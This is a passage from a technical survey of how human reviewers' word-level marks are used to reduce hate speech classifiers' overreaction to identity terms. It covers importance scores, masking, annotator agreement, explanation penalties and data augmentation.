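Instructions for collecting human rationales have a similar ambiguity. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), annotators marked the smallest set of words sufficient for the label. In one task in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) told people to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. Annotators following either instruction would mark "hate" and "Muslims" in "I hate all Muslims". An XMD reviewer might remove "Muslims" as a reason for the label, and a model trained on both kinds of marks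 would then get contradictory targets.

### Which importance scores can express the difference

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replace the single importance score with two. For a text that the classifier calls hateful, they define roughly:

Necessity of w = probability that the flag disappears when another word replaces w

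Sufficiency of w = probability that putting w into a similar, unflagged text causes a flag

In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

To estimate necessity, the researchers blank out "women", sometimes with other words, and use a language model to fill the gaps. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women" and replace other words. If 9 of 10 replacements for "women" remove the flag, its necessity is about 0.9. If the classifier flags 8 of 10 new sentences built around "women", its sufficiency is about 0.8, a clear sign that the classifier overreacts to the word. The actual method weights the variants by how many words were replaced. The language model was trained only on harmless texts. Otherwise it might complete a sentence about women with an insult,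 and the classifier would rightly flag the sentence for the insult.

The two scores also indicate different faults. Balkır and colleagues expected classifiers with high sufficiency for identity terms to flag harmless sentences about those groups. When necessity is low, the classifier gives too little weight to the target and may flag negative sentences about things that are not protected groups, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

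The usual single scores can't separate these faults. Suppose that only "hate" and "women" matter in the sentence "I hate women". Classifier A gives a probability of 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. Classifier B adds 0.5 for each word present. Both are certain that the sentence is hateful, but B also gives 0.5 to any harmless sentence about women.

| Measure for "women" | A: needs both words | B: adds 0.5 per word |
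|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability with "women" but without "hate" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction with "hate" | 1 | 0 |

SHAP gives "women" the same score in both classifiers. Occlusion gives it a higher score in A, the better classifier, so a reviewer who goes by the strength of the highlighting would correct the wrong model first. The sampling-and-occlusion method comes closer to what the reviewer needs because it varies the neighbouring words. In the variants without "hate", "women" scores 0 in A and 0.5 in B.

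The interaction in the last row is the effect of the two words together minus the effect of each alone:

Interaction = f(both) − f(only "hate") − f(only "women") + f(neither)

A reviewer who could mark interactions between words could tell the model to rely less on "women" alone but keep relying on "women" combined with "hate". Yao and colleagues (2021), as described by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, had people write such rules, including one that raises the interaction score of an insult and the word after it. Writing rules takes more expertise than clicking on words.

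Another option is to give a whole phrase one score. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for explaining large language models in which users group words into phrases themselves. Six people with machine learning experience rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7, and four novices rated it at 3.0. None of the tasks involved hate speech, and the tool doesn't train a model on the results. With one score for "hate all Muslims", though, a reviewer wouldn't have to judge the word "Muslims" on its own.

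### Sorting words into four types

Ramponi and Tonelli asked whether each word is potentially hateful and whether it relates to a minority identity, instead of the harder question of what a model should rely on. Each word falls into one of four types, depending on the two answers.

| | Related to a minority identity | Not related to one |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially hateful | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "kill", "idiots", "stupid", swear words |
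| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "nigerian", "LGBT" | "people", "RT", "streets", "yeah" |

They found the candidates with pointwise mutual information, a statistic that compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [share of texts with both ÷ (share with the word × share with the label)]

If 2% of posts contain a word and 10% are hateful, we would expect 0.2% of all posts to be hateful and contain the word by chance. If the actual share is 1%, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is clearly positive. The researchers calculated each word's PMI for Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, put the values on a common scale and averaged them. As a result, words that predict hate on several platforms ranked higher, and words specific to one platform, such as "RT", ranked lower.

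The top 200 entries were word pieces, because BERT splits rarer words into parts. "Homophobia", for example, becomes "homo" and "phobia". Two annotators saw each piece in five randomly chosen posts and judged it. Both had a background in linguistics and experience of working against hate speech with non-governmental organisations.

Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.69. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

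κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.69 corresponds to agreement on about 81% of the word pieces, if two people guessing at random would agree on 40%. After the annotators discussed their differences, kappa rose to 0.83, or about 90% agreement on the same assumption. Some differences were slips and easy to correct. Others concerned ambiguous word pieces, or reflected a real difference of opinion that discussion did not resolve. The researchers kept only the pieces on which both annotators agreed in the end, which left 40 spurious identity terms and 82 other spurious pieces.

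Some decisions are unconvincing even where reviewers agreed. The second group includes "burn" and "murdered", while "kill" counts as potentially hateful. All three words can appear in news reports as well as in threats, and five posts are little evidence for a decision.

### Masking the words judged spurious

To test how useful these judgments are, Ramponi and Tonelli replaced every spurious identity term in the training texts with the same special symbol, a method they call masking. If the terms were deleted instead, the classifier may learn to associate the surrounding words with hate. Masking allows it to associate the symbol with hate, which should do no harm on the test texts because the symbol never appears in them.

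They trained BERT on each platform and tested it on the other three. The false positive rates below cover only harmless test posts that contain one of the identity terms. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Change to the training texts | Twitter to Stormfront: false positive rate | Twitter to Stormfront: F1 | All out-of-domain tests: false positive rate | All out-of-domain tests: F1 |
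|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 67.7 | 23.6% | 64.0 |
| Identity terms deleted | 21.7% | 67.0 | 17.2% | 62.6 |
| Identity terms masked | 11.6% | 63.1 | 11.8% | 62.0 |
| Other spurious pieces masked | 36.9% | 67.1 | 23.2% | 63.9 |

For the model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, masking the identity terms cut false positives by almost three quarters and lowered F1 by 4.6 points. On average, masking cut false positives by half and lowered F1 by 2 points. The drop in false positives is much larger than the variation between training runs. The loss of F1 on Stormfront is less certain, because it varied by about 3 points from run to run. In the Stormfront test, deleting the terms instead of masking them removed nearly half the false positives and lowered F1 by less than one point.

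Masking the other 82 pieces barely changed either measure. Removing the association between "people" and hate did not make the model noticeably better on other platforms, though it may be right in principle. Reviewers with little time should probably look at identity terms first.

The experiment shows that a brief human judgment of words can greatly reduce overreaction, but it did not test explanations, because the candidate words came from word counts in the datasets and the annotators never saw what a model had relied on. Word counts cannot show whether a word influences BERT, and "race" and "brown" hardly influenced it on Gab. The work is best understood as a carefully made list of sensitive words and a test of how well two trained people agree when they sort words without seeing them in a sentence.

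### How far reviewers agree

People agree less when they mark reasons in individual posts. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In HateXplain, where three crowd workers labelled each post and marked the words they based their label on, alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the words. In HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. The Brazilian annotators were experts and chose between two labels instead of three, so the higher agreement may come from the people, the task or both.

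The researchers also computed the overlap between annotators, which is the number of words both marked divided by the number that either marked. It was 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain. One HateXplain post insults supporters of immigration and of Islamic refugees. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two also marked "illegal", while the third marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture" instead. The third annotator also labelled the post offensive, not hateful. The overlap between the two who agreed on the label was at least 0.83, while the third annotator's overlap with them was 0.56 and 0.44.

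"Islamic" and "illegal" are also on the lists of spurious words that both of Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators approved. The two groups of annotators do not necessarily contradict each other, because Ramponi and Tonelli's judged whether a word is generally a sign of hate, while the other group judged what made a particular post hateful. A developer who treats marks from one task as if they came from the other will correct the wrong thing.

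Different labels do not always come from different reasons. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at HateXplain posts on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Pairs who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.59, and pairs who chose the same label had 0.57, which is no significant difference. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label. These people saw the same evidence but drew the line in different places, and no correction to a word can settle that. (The overlap is higher than the 0.35 for the whole dataset, probably because the comparison leaves out posts that any annotator considered normal.)

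Tools such as XMD display the dataset's label as the correct one. But annotators disagreed on the label for 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts, according to Muhumuza and colleagues, so a reviewer will often have to give reasons for a label they would not have chosen. Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own label before marking words, because people are prone to error when they explain the choices of others.

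Marks that differ can be combined in several ways. In the immigration post, two of three annotators marked "liberal" and one marked "idiot". A majority vote keeps "liberal" and drops "idiot", while a graded target gives them 0.67 and 0.33. Muscato and colleagues trained models on both kinds of target and found that graded marks generally captured the variation between people better. For one training method on HateXplain, label accuracy was 69.6% with majority marks and between 68.4% and 68.7% with graded ones, so the choice made little difference. They did not measure bias against groups.

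The cautious way to make corrections is to penalise a word only where reviewers agree, as Ramponi and Tonelli did with their lists. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also recommend using several reviewers instead of one, and letting them check and change their marks before training. However, none of the agreement figures above comes from people correcting a model's explanations. Seeing the same highlighted words could make reviewers agree more, or it could lead them all to the same mistake.

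### Whether members of the named groups mark differently

It may matter whether a reviewer is Muslim when the word under review is "Muslim". The best evidence on which words people mark comes from other tasks. Jakobsen and colleagues collected marks from 744 people on two tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews and answering common-sense questions. The people were in six groups, defined by age and by whether they were Black, Latino or white. Even when all six groups agreed on the label, they marked different words. Young Black annotators differed most from the others, especially on sentiment. The explanations of 16 language models tended to match the marks of older and white annotators best. Each text had only one annotator per group, so the differences show up only in averages over many texts.

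Researchers studying hate speech have compared annotators' labels rather than their marks. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic. For posts about Muslims, outsiders erred in both directions. A case study in *Variationist* (2024) found that the association between the word "gay" and a hateful label varied with the annotators' sexual orientation, possibly because straight annotators sometimes use the word as a shortcut. If so, a reviewer may share the overreaction that he or she is supposed to correct, and so see nothing wrong with an explanation that highlights "gay".

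Reviewers recruited from the group in question also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Alpha within the groups was only 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21. In interviews, some annotators traced their judgments to personal history, and it was often unclear from the posts who was speaking. This disagreement may partly explain why the models that Chance and Chang tested matched community judgments so poorly. Slurs are an especially hard case, though, and members of a group would probably agree more readily that "gay" in "I am a gay man" is no reason for a flag.

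None of these studies compares the words that members of a targeted group and outsiders mark in the same hateful posts. Most existing datasets could not be used for this comparison. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half do not report who the annotators were. Muhumuza and colleagues note that HateXplain lacks this information.

Collecting new marks takes time and requires reviewers to read slurs and threats aimed at people like themselves. Because members of a group disagree, one member cannot represent the rest, and each additional reviewer has to read this abuse too. Muhumuza and colleagues still recommend including such reviewers, but only as volunteers who receive proper pay, clear warnings about the content and mental health support.

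## Penalising the model for relying on marked words

A reviewer's marks change nothing until developers train the model on them. Most developers do this by adding an explanation penalty to the classification loss. Kennedy and colleagues did so with a fixed list, and the same kind of penalty works with a reviewer's corrections. For one training text, the loss is

L = L′ + α × Σ d(s(w), t(w))

As in the earlier formula, L′ is the classification loss, s(w) is the importance score of word w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum now runs over the words the reviewer marked in that text, and d measures the distance between a word's score and its target t(w), which is 0 for "rely less" and 1 for "rely more". Unmarked words add nothing to the sum, so the model can use them as before. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) describe this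 method as the dominant way of learning from highlighted words, although they found almost no studies that compare it with others.

### From input gradients to identity terms

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the penalty for neural networks in general. It measures each input's importance by the gradient. For each example, an expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and the penalty is the sum of the squared gradients at those inputs.

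One test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 55% of the test images correctly. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, similar to that of a network trained on images without squares.

People mark the inputs in each example separately, because an input may be irrelevant in one example and relevant in another. This suits a word like "Muslim", which a fixed list has to treat the same way everywhere. Ross and colleagues left the marked inputs in the data and only discouraged the model from using them, since people make mistakes when they mark.

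Liu and Avci (2019) applied the idea to toxic comments in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small neural network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, computed importance scores with integrated gradients, and set a target score of 0 for every identity term on a list. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and the score of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. On template sentences, the false positive rate difference dropped from 2.77 to 0.01. F1 on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 72.8 to 75.2. Replacing all identity terms with one special symbol also removed the difference on the templates, but it lowered F1 to 60.7.

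The improvement on real comments was smaller. Among comments that contained identity terms, the share of false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. Liu and Avci admit that their classifier ignores an identity term even when someone uses the term itself as an insult, and that a hand-picked list has the usual drawbacks of a blacklist. They suggest extracting the problematic terms from the model instead.

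In another experiment, they applied the penalty to a classifier they had already trained. After two more passes through the data, the false positive rate difference on the templates was 0.00 and F1 was 72.0, almost the same as before. Developers can therefore correct an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

### The trouble with a target of 1

A target of 0 has a clear meaning for every kind of importance score, but the meaning of a target of 1 depends on the scale. For example, if the model's output is a probability, the integrated gradients scores of a text cannot add up to more than 1. When a reviewer marks two words with "rely more", both can then reach 1 only if other words receive negative scores, which is an unintended effect.

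Ross and colleagues only pushed scores down, because they did not know in advance how large a relevant feature's score should be. Liu and Avci tried a target score of 1 for a list of swear words and insults. With 5% of the training data, the average scores of five such words ended up between 0.40 and 0.67, compared with almost zero in the ordinary model. Accuracy improved clearly with 1% or 5% of the data, but the benefit shrank with more data because the ordinary model learned to rely on these words by itself. "Rely more" marks are therefore most useful when labelled texts are scarce. Correcting overreaction to identity terms mainly requires "rely less" marks.

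### Squared and absolute distance

The two common choices for d are the squared distance, (s − t)², and the absolute distance, |s − t|. If "Muslim" has a score of 0.5 and a target of 0, the squared distance is 0.25 and the absolute distance is 0.5. These sizes matter less than how strongly each distance moves the score towards the target.

For a score s and a target t of 0, the gradient of the squared distance is 2 × (s − t), which is 1 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.1 at a score of 0.05. The gradient of the absolute distance is 1 at both scores. Squared distance therefore mainly reduces the worst overreactions and may leave many small ones, while absolute distance lowers the score with the same strength until it reaches the target.

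In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six distances on sentiment analysis, where the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. They trained on short film reviews in which every word had a target of 0 or 1, and tested on longer film reviews from another dataset. When scores were calculated by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, accuracy was 89.8% without a penalty, 90.0% with squared distance and 95.5% with absolute distance.

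They say this is because most of the other distances penalise departures from the marks too heavily, given that the important words in a review are not all equally important. This does not fit squared distance, which is the more lenient of the two because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Chance may account for part of the gap, because each figure is an average of only three runs and the standard deviation without a penalty was 6.8 points. With a different kind of importance score, the two distances gave almost the same accuracy. No distance was consistently best on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

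### Choosing the strength

If α is too small, the marks have no effect. If it is too large, the classification loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. Developers normally choose such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out texts. Ross and colleagues warn against this, because held-out texts from the same source contain the same false associations.

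They recommend raising α until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal. In the earlier example, the squared scores of "Muslim" and "woman" added up to 4.25 and the classification loss was about 1.6, so an α of about 0.4 would balance them for that sentence. In the digit experiments, setting α ten times too high or too low made little difference. Hate speech classifiers may be more sensitive to α, since Kennedy and colleagues found clearly fewer false positives on news articles with α = 1 than with α = 0.1.

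Liu and Avci chose the penalty strength, α, by F1 on held-out Wikipedia comments. Ross and colleagues advise against this practice, but the penalty still removed most of the bias on templates. Liu and Avci's final value was one million, compared with 1,000 in most of the experiments by Ross and colleagues. These values are a poor guide to how strict each penalty was, because the importance scores have different scales. For a moderation classifier, it would be safer to choose α on texts where the marked word and the label are not correlated, such as template sentences, and to keep a separate set for the final test.

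### The added computation

Importance scores change whenever the model changes, so the training procedure has to recompute them at every training step. For gradient scores, it also has to compute how the gradient depends on the model's parameters. Training the Wikipedia classifier took one minute without the penalty and 30 minutes with it. Most of the extra time went into the 50 steps of integrated gradients. With 10 steps, training took six minutes. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding takes even less computation because it needs no such steps.

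Methods that delete words at random, such as LIME, are much slower than gradients. On newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues needed 2.59 seconds for a LIME explanation and about 0.0005 seconds for a gradient. At LIME's speed, one pass over the 95,692 Wikipedia comments would take almost three days.

The added training time also depends on how many texts contain marks. A text without marks has no penalty, so the procedure can skip computing importance scores for it. If a reviewer has corrected 300 comments, the penalty adds little training time even when the scores are slow to compute. But a correction to a common word in a dataset-level ranking can require scores for thousands of texts.

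### What a mark does in a linear model

A linear model such as logistic regression shows most simply how the penalty works. It gives each word a fixed weight v, adds the weights of the words in a text to a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + Σ v))

Machine learning researchers call b the bias, which here has nothing to do with unfairness. Suppose b is −1, "Muslim" has a weight of 2.5, and the other words in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" have weights of 0. The sum is then 1.5, and the probability of "hate" is 0.82. Deleting "Muslim" lowers the sum by 2.5, whatever the other words are. A word's occlusion score therefore equals its weight if it is computed from the sum instead of the probability.

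Now suppose a reviewer marks "Muslim" with "rely less" in n texts. With squared distance, the penalty over all of them is n × α × v². Training lowers it in small steps, and one step changes the weight by

change in v = −2 × η × α × n × v

where η is the step size. If η × α is 0.004 and there are 100 marks, the weight falls by 2.0 to 0.5. The sum for the sentence is then −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, below the usual threshold. With 50 marks, the weight falls by only 1.0 and the probability is 0.62, so the site still flags the comment. The reduction is proportional to the number of marks.

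This calculation leaves out the classification loss, which pushes the weight back up as long as "Muslim" appears mostly in hateful training texts. After many steps, the weight settles where this upward push balances the penalty's downward push.

Because the word has a single weight, marks in some texts affect every other text that contains it. The probability for "My Muslim neighbour called" also drops from 0.82 to 0.38, although no reviewer has seen this sentence. Hateful texts score lower too. If "hate" has a weight of 1.5, "I hate every Muslim" falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and the site still flags it. A subtler threat, in which the other words add only 0.3, falls from 0.86 to 0.45, and the site no longer flags it.

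### Why a correction may not carry over in a neural network

The importance score of a word in a neural network depends on the words around it. A small extension of the linear model has a similar effect:

sum = −1 + 2.5 × [Muslim] − 2.5 × [Muslim and agree]

Each bracket is 1 if the text contains the words in it and 0 if not. In "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the last two terms cancel, so the probability is 0.27. Deleting "Muslim" doesn't change it, so the word's score is 0. If all the marked texts contain "agree", the penalty is zero and the correction seems to have worked completely, but "My Muslim neighbour called" still gets a probability of 0.82. A network like BERT can form far more complicated combinations, and a reviewer would have little chance of spotting them.

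The training data favour a model that stops using "Muslim" only where the penalty applies. The word still helps to predict the labels of the unmarked texts, so a model that stops using it everywhere has a higher classification loss.

In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, correcting some examples did change how the network treated the rest. They made small images that a network could sort by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without correction, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough. But the second rule worked just as well as the first, so switching did not reduce the network's accuracy. A hate speech classifier that stops relying on the word "Muslim" usually has no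 equally good replacement in its training data.

A network can also meet its targets without changing what it relies on, even in the marked texts. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty on attention, the weights that each layer of a model such as BERT uses to mix information from different words. The penalty applied only to the top layer. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement between that layer's attention and the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement did not improve when measured with a method that traces the influence of words through all the layers (58.5 before, 58.4 after). The lower layers have already mixed information from different words before it reaches the top layer, so the top layer can give the marked words high weights while using information that came from other words.

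Reviewers can reduce the first problem by marking a word in varied contexts, or by correcting it in a dataset-level ranking so that the target applies to every text that contains the word. More marks do not help with the second problem, which depends on how the model computes the scores.

### Accuracy with simulated corrections

In XMD, Lee and colleagues measured how such a penalty affects accuracy, but no reviewer corrected anything in their tests. For sentiment analysis, they used marks that an earlier team had produced by applying an automatic rule to short film reviews. For hate speech, they used the group names from Kennedy and colleagues' fixed list.

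The most striking result was a rise in accuracy from 82.0% to 94.5% on long film reviews from another dataset. Two other teams trained the same language model on the same short reviews and tested it on the same long ones. The table gives accuracy for the first two experiments and F1 for the third.

| Experiment | Training runs | No penalty | Squared distance | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
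| Lee and colleagues | not given | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 3 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 95.5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 15 | 91.0 | not tested | 91.1 |

The gain of 12.5 points is largely due to an unusually low starting point. Over fifteen runs, a similar penalty on gradient scores gained 0.1 points on average, and the best version, which penalised attention, gained 2.1. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that some runs without a penalty performed badly on new data and that the penalty made such runs rarer. A comparison based on one unlucky run could therefore show a large improvement that most developers would not get.

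Results on other tasks are similar. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports tests of an attention penalty on 14 tasks with four language models. The penalty improved the average result on six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. Each combination had only three runs, so many of the gains and losses may be noise.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether marks in individual texts work better than a word list, by comparing the marks for the short reviews with two ready-made lists of sentiment words. With absolute distance and gradient scores, the marks gave 95.5% on the long film reviews and the lists gave 95.8%. The lists mostly did worse on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation. However, these lists contain words the model should use, whereas a list of identity terms contains words it should ignore, so the comparison may come out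 differently for identity terms.

For hate speech, Lee and colleagues trained on posts from Stormfront and tested on three other datasets, including HatEval, which consists of tweets, and Latent Hatred, which contains indirectly expressed hate speech. They applied the penalty to texts that the original model had classified correctly, texts it had classified wrongly, or both. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

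| Texts with a penalty | Distance | Stormfront | HatEval | Gab | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly classified | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correctly classified | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Wrongly classified | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Wrongly classified | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
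| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

The penalty improves ten of the 18 results on other datasets and worsens the other eight. On Gab, accuracy ranges from 59.3% to 67.9% depending on the setting, against 64.5% without a penalty. The setting with the best results on Gab and Latent Hatred has the worst on HatEval. A developer would have to choose a setting before seeing the new data, so the best figure in each column is not a fair estimate of the benefit.

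Corrections to wrong predictions gave the highest accuracy on two of the three datasets, but this is weak evidence that they are the most useful. The conclusion is plausible, since overreaction does its harm through wrongly flagged comments. However, Lee and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, and a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure of bias. If a model stops flagging harmless posts about Muslims but starts missing an equal number of hateful ones, its accuracy stays the same.

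### Training on human rationales for hate speech

Since 2021, several teams have trained hate speech classifiers on the human rationales in HateXplain. These are words that annotators marked to explain their own labels, not to correct a model's explanations, and they include many names of groups. A penalty that pulls the model towards these words can increase its reliance on identity terms. Muscato and colleagues give the example of the post that attacks supporters of immigration. After training on the words that most annotators had marked, the model also highlighted "islamic" and labelled the post as hate speech.

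Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT with a squared penalty on one small part of its attention and a strength of α = 10. Unlike a correction in XMD, a HateXplain rationale gives every word a target, which is 0 for words that nobody marked. The penalty applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful, so a harmless comment such as "As a Muslim woman, I agree" never contributes to it, even though a model needs to rely less on identity terms in this kind of text.

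The researchers compared their model with earlier ones on three measures of bias. Each measure is an AUC calculated over different pairs of toxic and harmless posts. The one that most directly shows overreaction to mentions of a group pairs harmless posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not.

| Training of the model | Both posts mention the group | Only the harmless post does | Only the toxic post does |
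|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, attention trained on rationales (2021) | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT, first trained to fill in hidden rationales (2022) | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Both earlier methods improved all three measures over BERT trained on labels alone. The gain in the middle column was about 0.04, which suggests human rationales can slightly reduce overreaction even though they contain identity terms. A model that learns to recognise insults and threats as the reason for a label may depend less on the name of the group. The newer model is better than plain BERT in two columns and worse in the first.

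The differences from the earlier models probably come from features of the set-up other than the penalty. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100, the bias measure in the first column stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, even though the model's explanations changed substantially, with the score for overlap between its attention and the human marks rising from 0.02 to 0.57.

One of their examples shows why attention can mislead a reviewer. In a harmless post with a reclaimed slur, 99% of the trained attention went to the slur, but the model still classified the post as harmless. Attention shows which words the model draws on, but not whether they push the prediction towards or away from "hateful".

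Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied a different kind of fairness. They measured how well a model's importance scores matched the human marks on posts about each of eight groups, then took the difference between the best and worst groups. They trained the model to predict the marked words as a second task instead of penalising its importance scores. Hartmann and Sonntag mention one comparison in which such a second task needed more examples than a penalty and worked slightly less well.

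Training on the marks narrowed the difference between groups only from 0.058 to 0.052. A separate technique narrowed it to 0.036. It trains a second network to guess the group from the model's internal representation of the post, and trains the model to make the guess fail. Combining the two narrowed the difference to 0.030. The effect of the marks alone is too small to count for much, especially as the ordinary model's accuracy is 69.2% in one of the paper's experiments and 74.8% in another. A smaller difference also means only that the explanations are about equally good for each group. Talukdar and colleagues did not test whether the model wrongly flags fewer harmless posts about any group.

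## Other ways to apply a correction: edited data, added layers and disabled features

An explanation penalty requires computing importance scores at every training step. Developers who cannot change their training procedure this much have simpler options. Of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, eleven applied people's feedback at least partly by changing the training data. Other tools add small layers to the model or switch off parts of it. A prompted language model often gets no further training, so developers have to put the correction in its instructions.

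### Deleting marked words over several rounds

The simplest edit is to delete a marked word from every training text and train again. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried this on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME explanations showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the post headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each topic as an out-of-domain test, and the classifier's accuracy on these was 57.3%, hardly better than guessing.

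They also cleaned the training data by hand and trained a second classifier. It was less accurate than the first on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who compared the two only on newsgroup posts would have chosen the first, which generalized worse.

Ten crowd workers then reviewed the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post and marked the words to delete, producing ten new classifiers. Five other workers reviewed each of these, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages, but average accuracy on those pages rose with each round. Repeating the review helps because a classifier that can no longer use "Posting" relies more on other clues, such as the names of frequent posters, and these become visible only in the next explanation.

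When a program picked posts with little overlap between their explanations, workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for random posts. The resulting classifiers were also more accurate than those from random posts. The workers mostly agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

Deleting "Host" everywhere does no harm, because the word has nothing to do with religion in any post. Identity terms are harder to handle. Deleting "Muslim" everywhere because a reviewer marked it in one text has the same drawbacks as deleting the words on a sensitive-word list.

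Deleting a word from the training texts may not be enough for a newer model such as BERT. The newsgroup classifier worked with word counts, so a word missing from the training data could not influence it. BERT already has an embedding for "Muslim" from training on general text. If "Islamic" still appears in hateful training texts, the classifier may react to "Muslim" too, unless the site also deletes "Muslim" from every new comment.

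### Adding altered copies of a text

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a method that corrects a classifier by adding edited copies of texts to its training data alongside the originals. It starts with a few labelled texts and a larger supply of unlabelled ones. In each round it picks a text, usually one the classifier is unsure about, and shows a reviewer the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer only supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong, the reviewer marks the words that should not have counted. For each marked word, the program makes a fixed number of copies of the text, changing only that word and keeping the label, and then retrains the classifier. With three copies per word, marking five words adds 15 texts.

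Suppose the classifier correctly flags "All muslims are terrorists and need to be deported from this country", and the reviewer marks "muslims". One copy could be "All christians are terrorists and need to be deported from this country", also with the label "hate". The two texts differ only in the name of the group, so the classifier gains nothing here by treating the two names differently. A linear model that gives both texts the same score must satisfy

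(v₁ + rest) − (v₂ + rest) = 0, so v₁ = v₂

where v₁ is the weight of "muslims", v₂ is the weight of "christians" and "rest" is the contribution of the other words. Teso and Kersting use a similar argument for a classifier that separates the labels by the widest possible margin, although there it applies only to copies that lie exactly on the margin. The copy therefore pushes the two weights towards each other, whereas an explanation penalty pushes the weight of the marked word towards zero. The weights could also become equal because "christians" rises.

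The label kept from the original text can also be wrong. If the program replaces "muslims" with "landlords", the edited copy is no longer hate speech under the usual definition, but the classifier still learns to label it as hate speech. Almost any replacement works for a word such as "football", but an identity term should be replaced with the name of another protected group.

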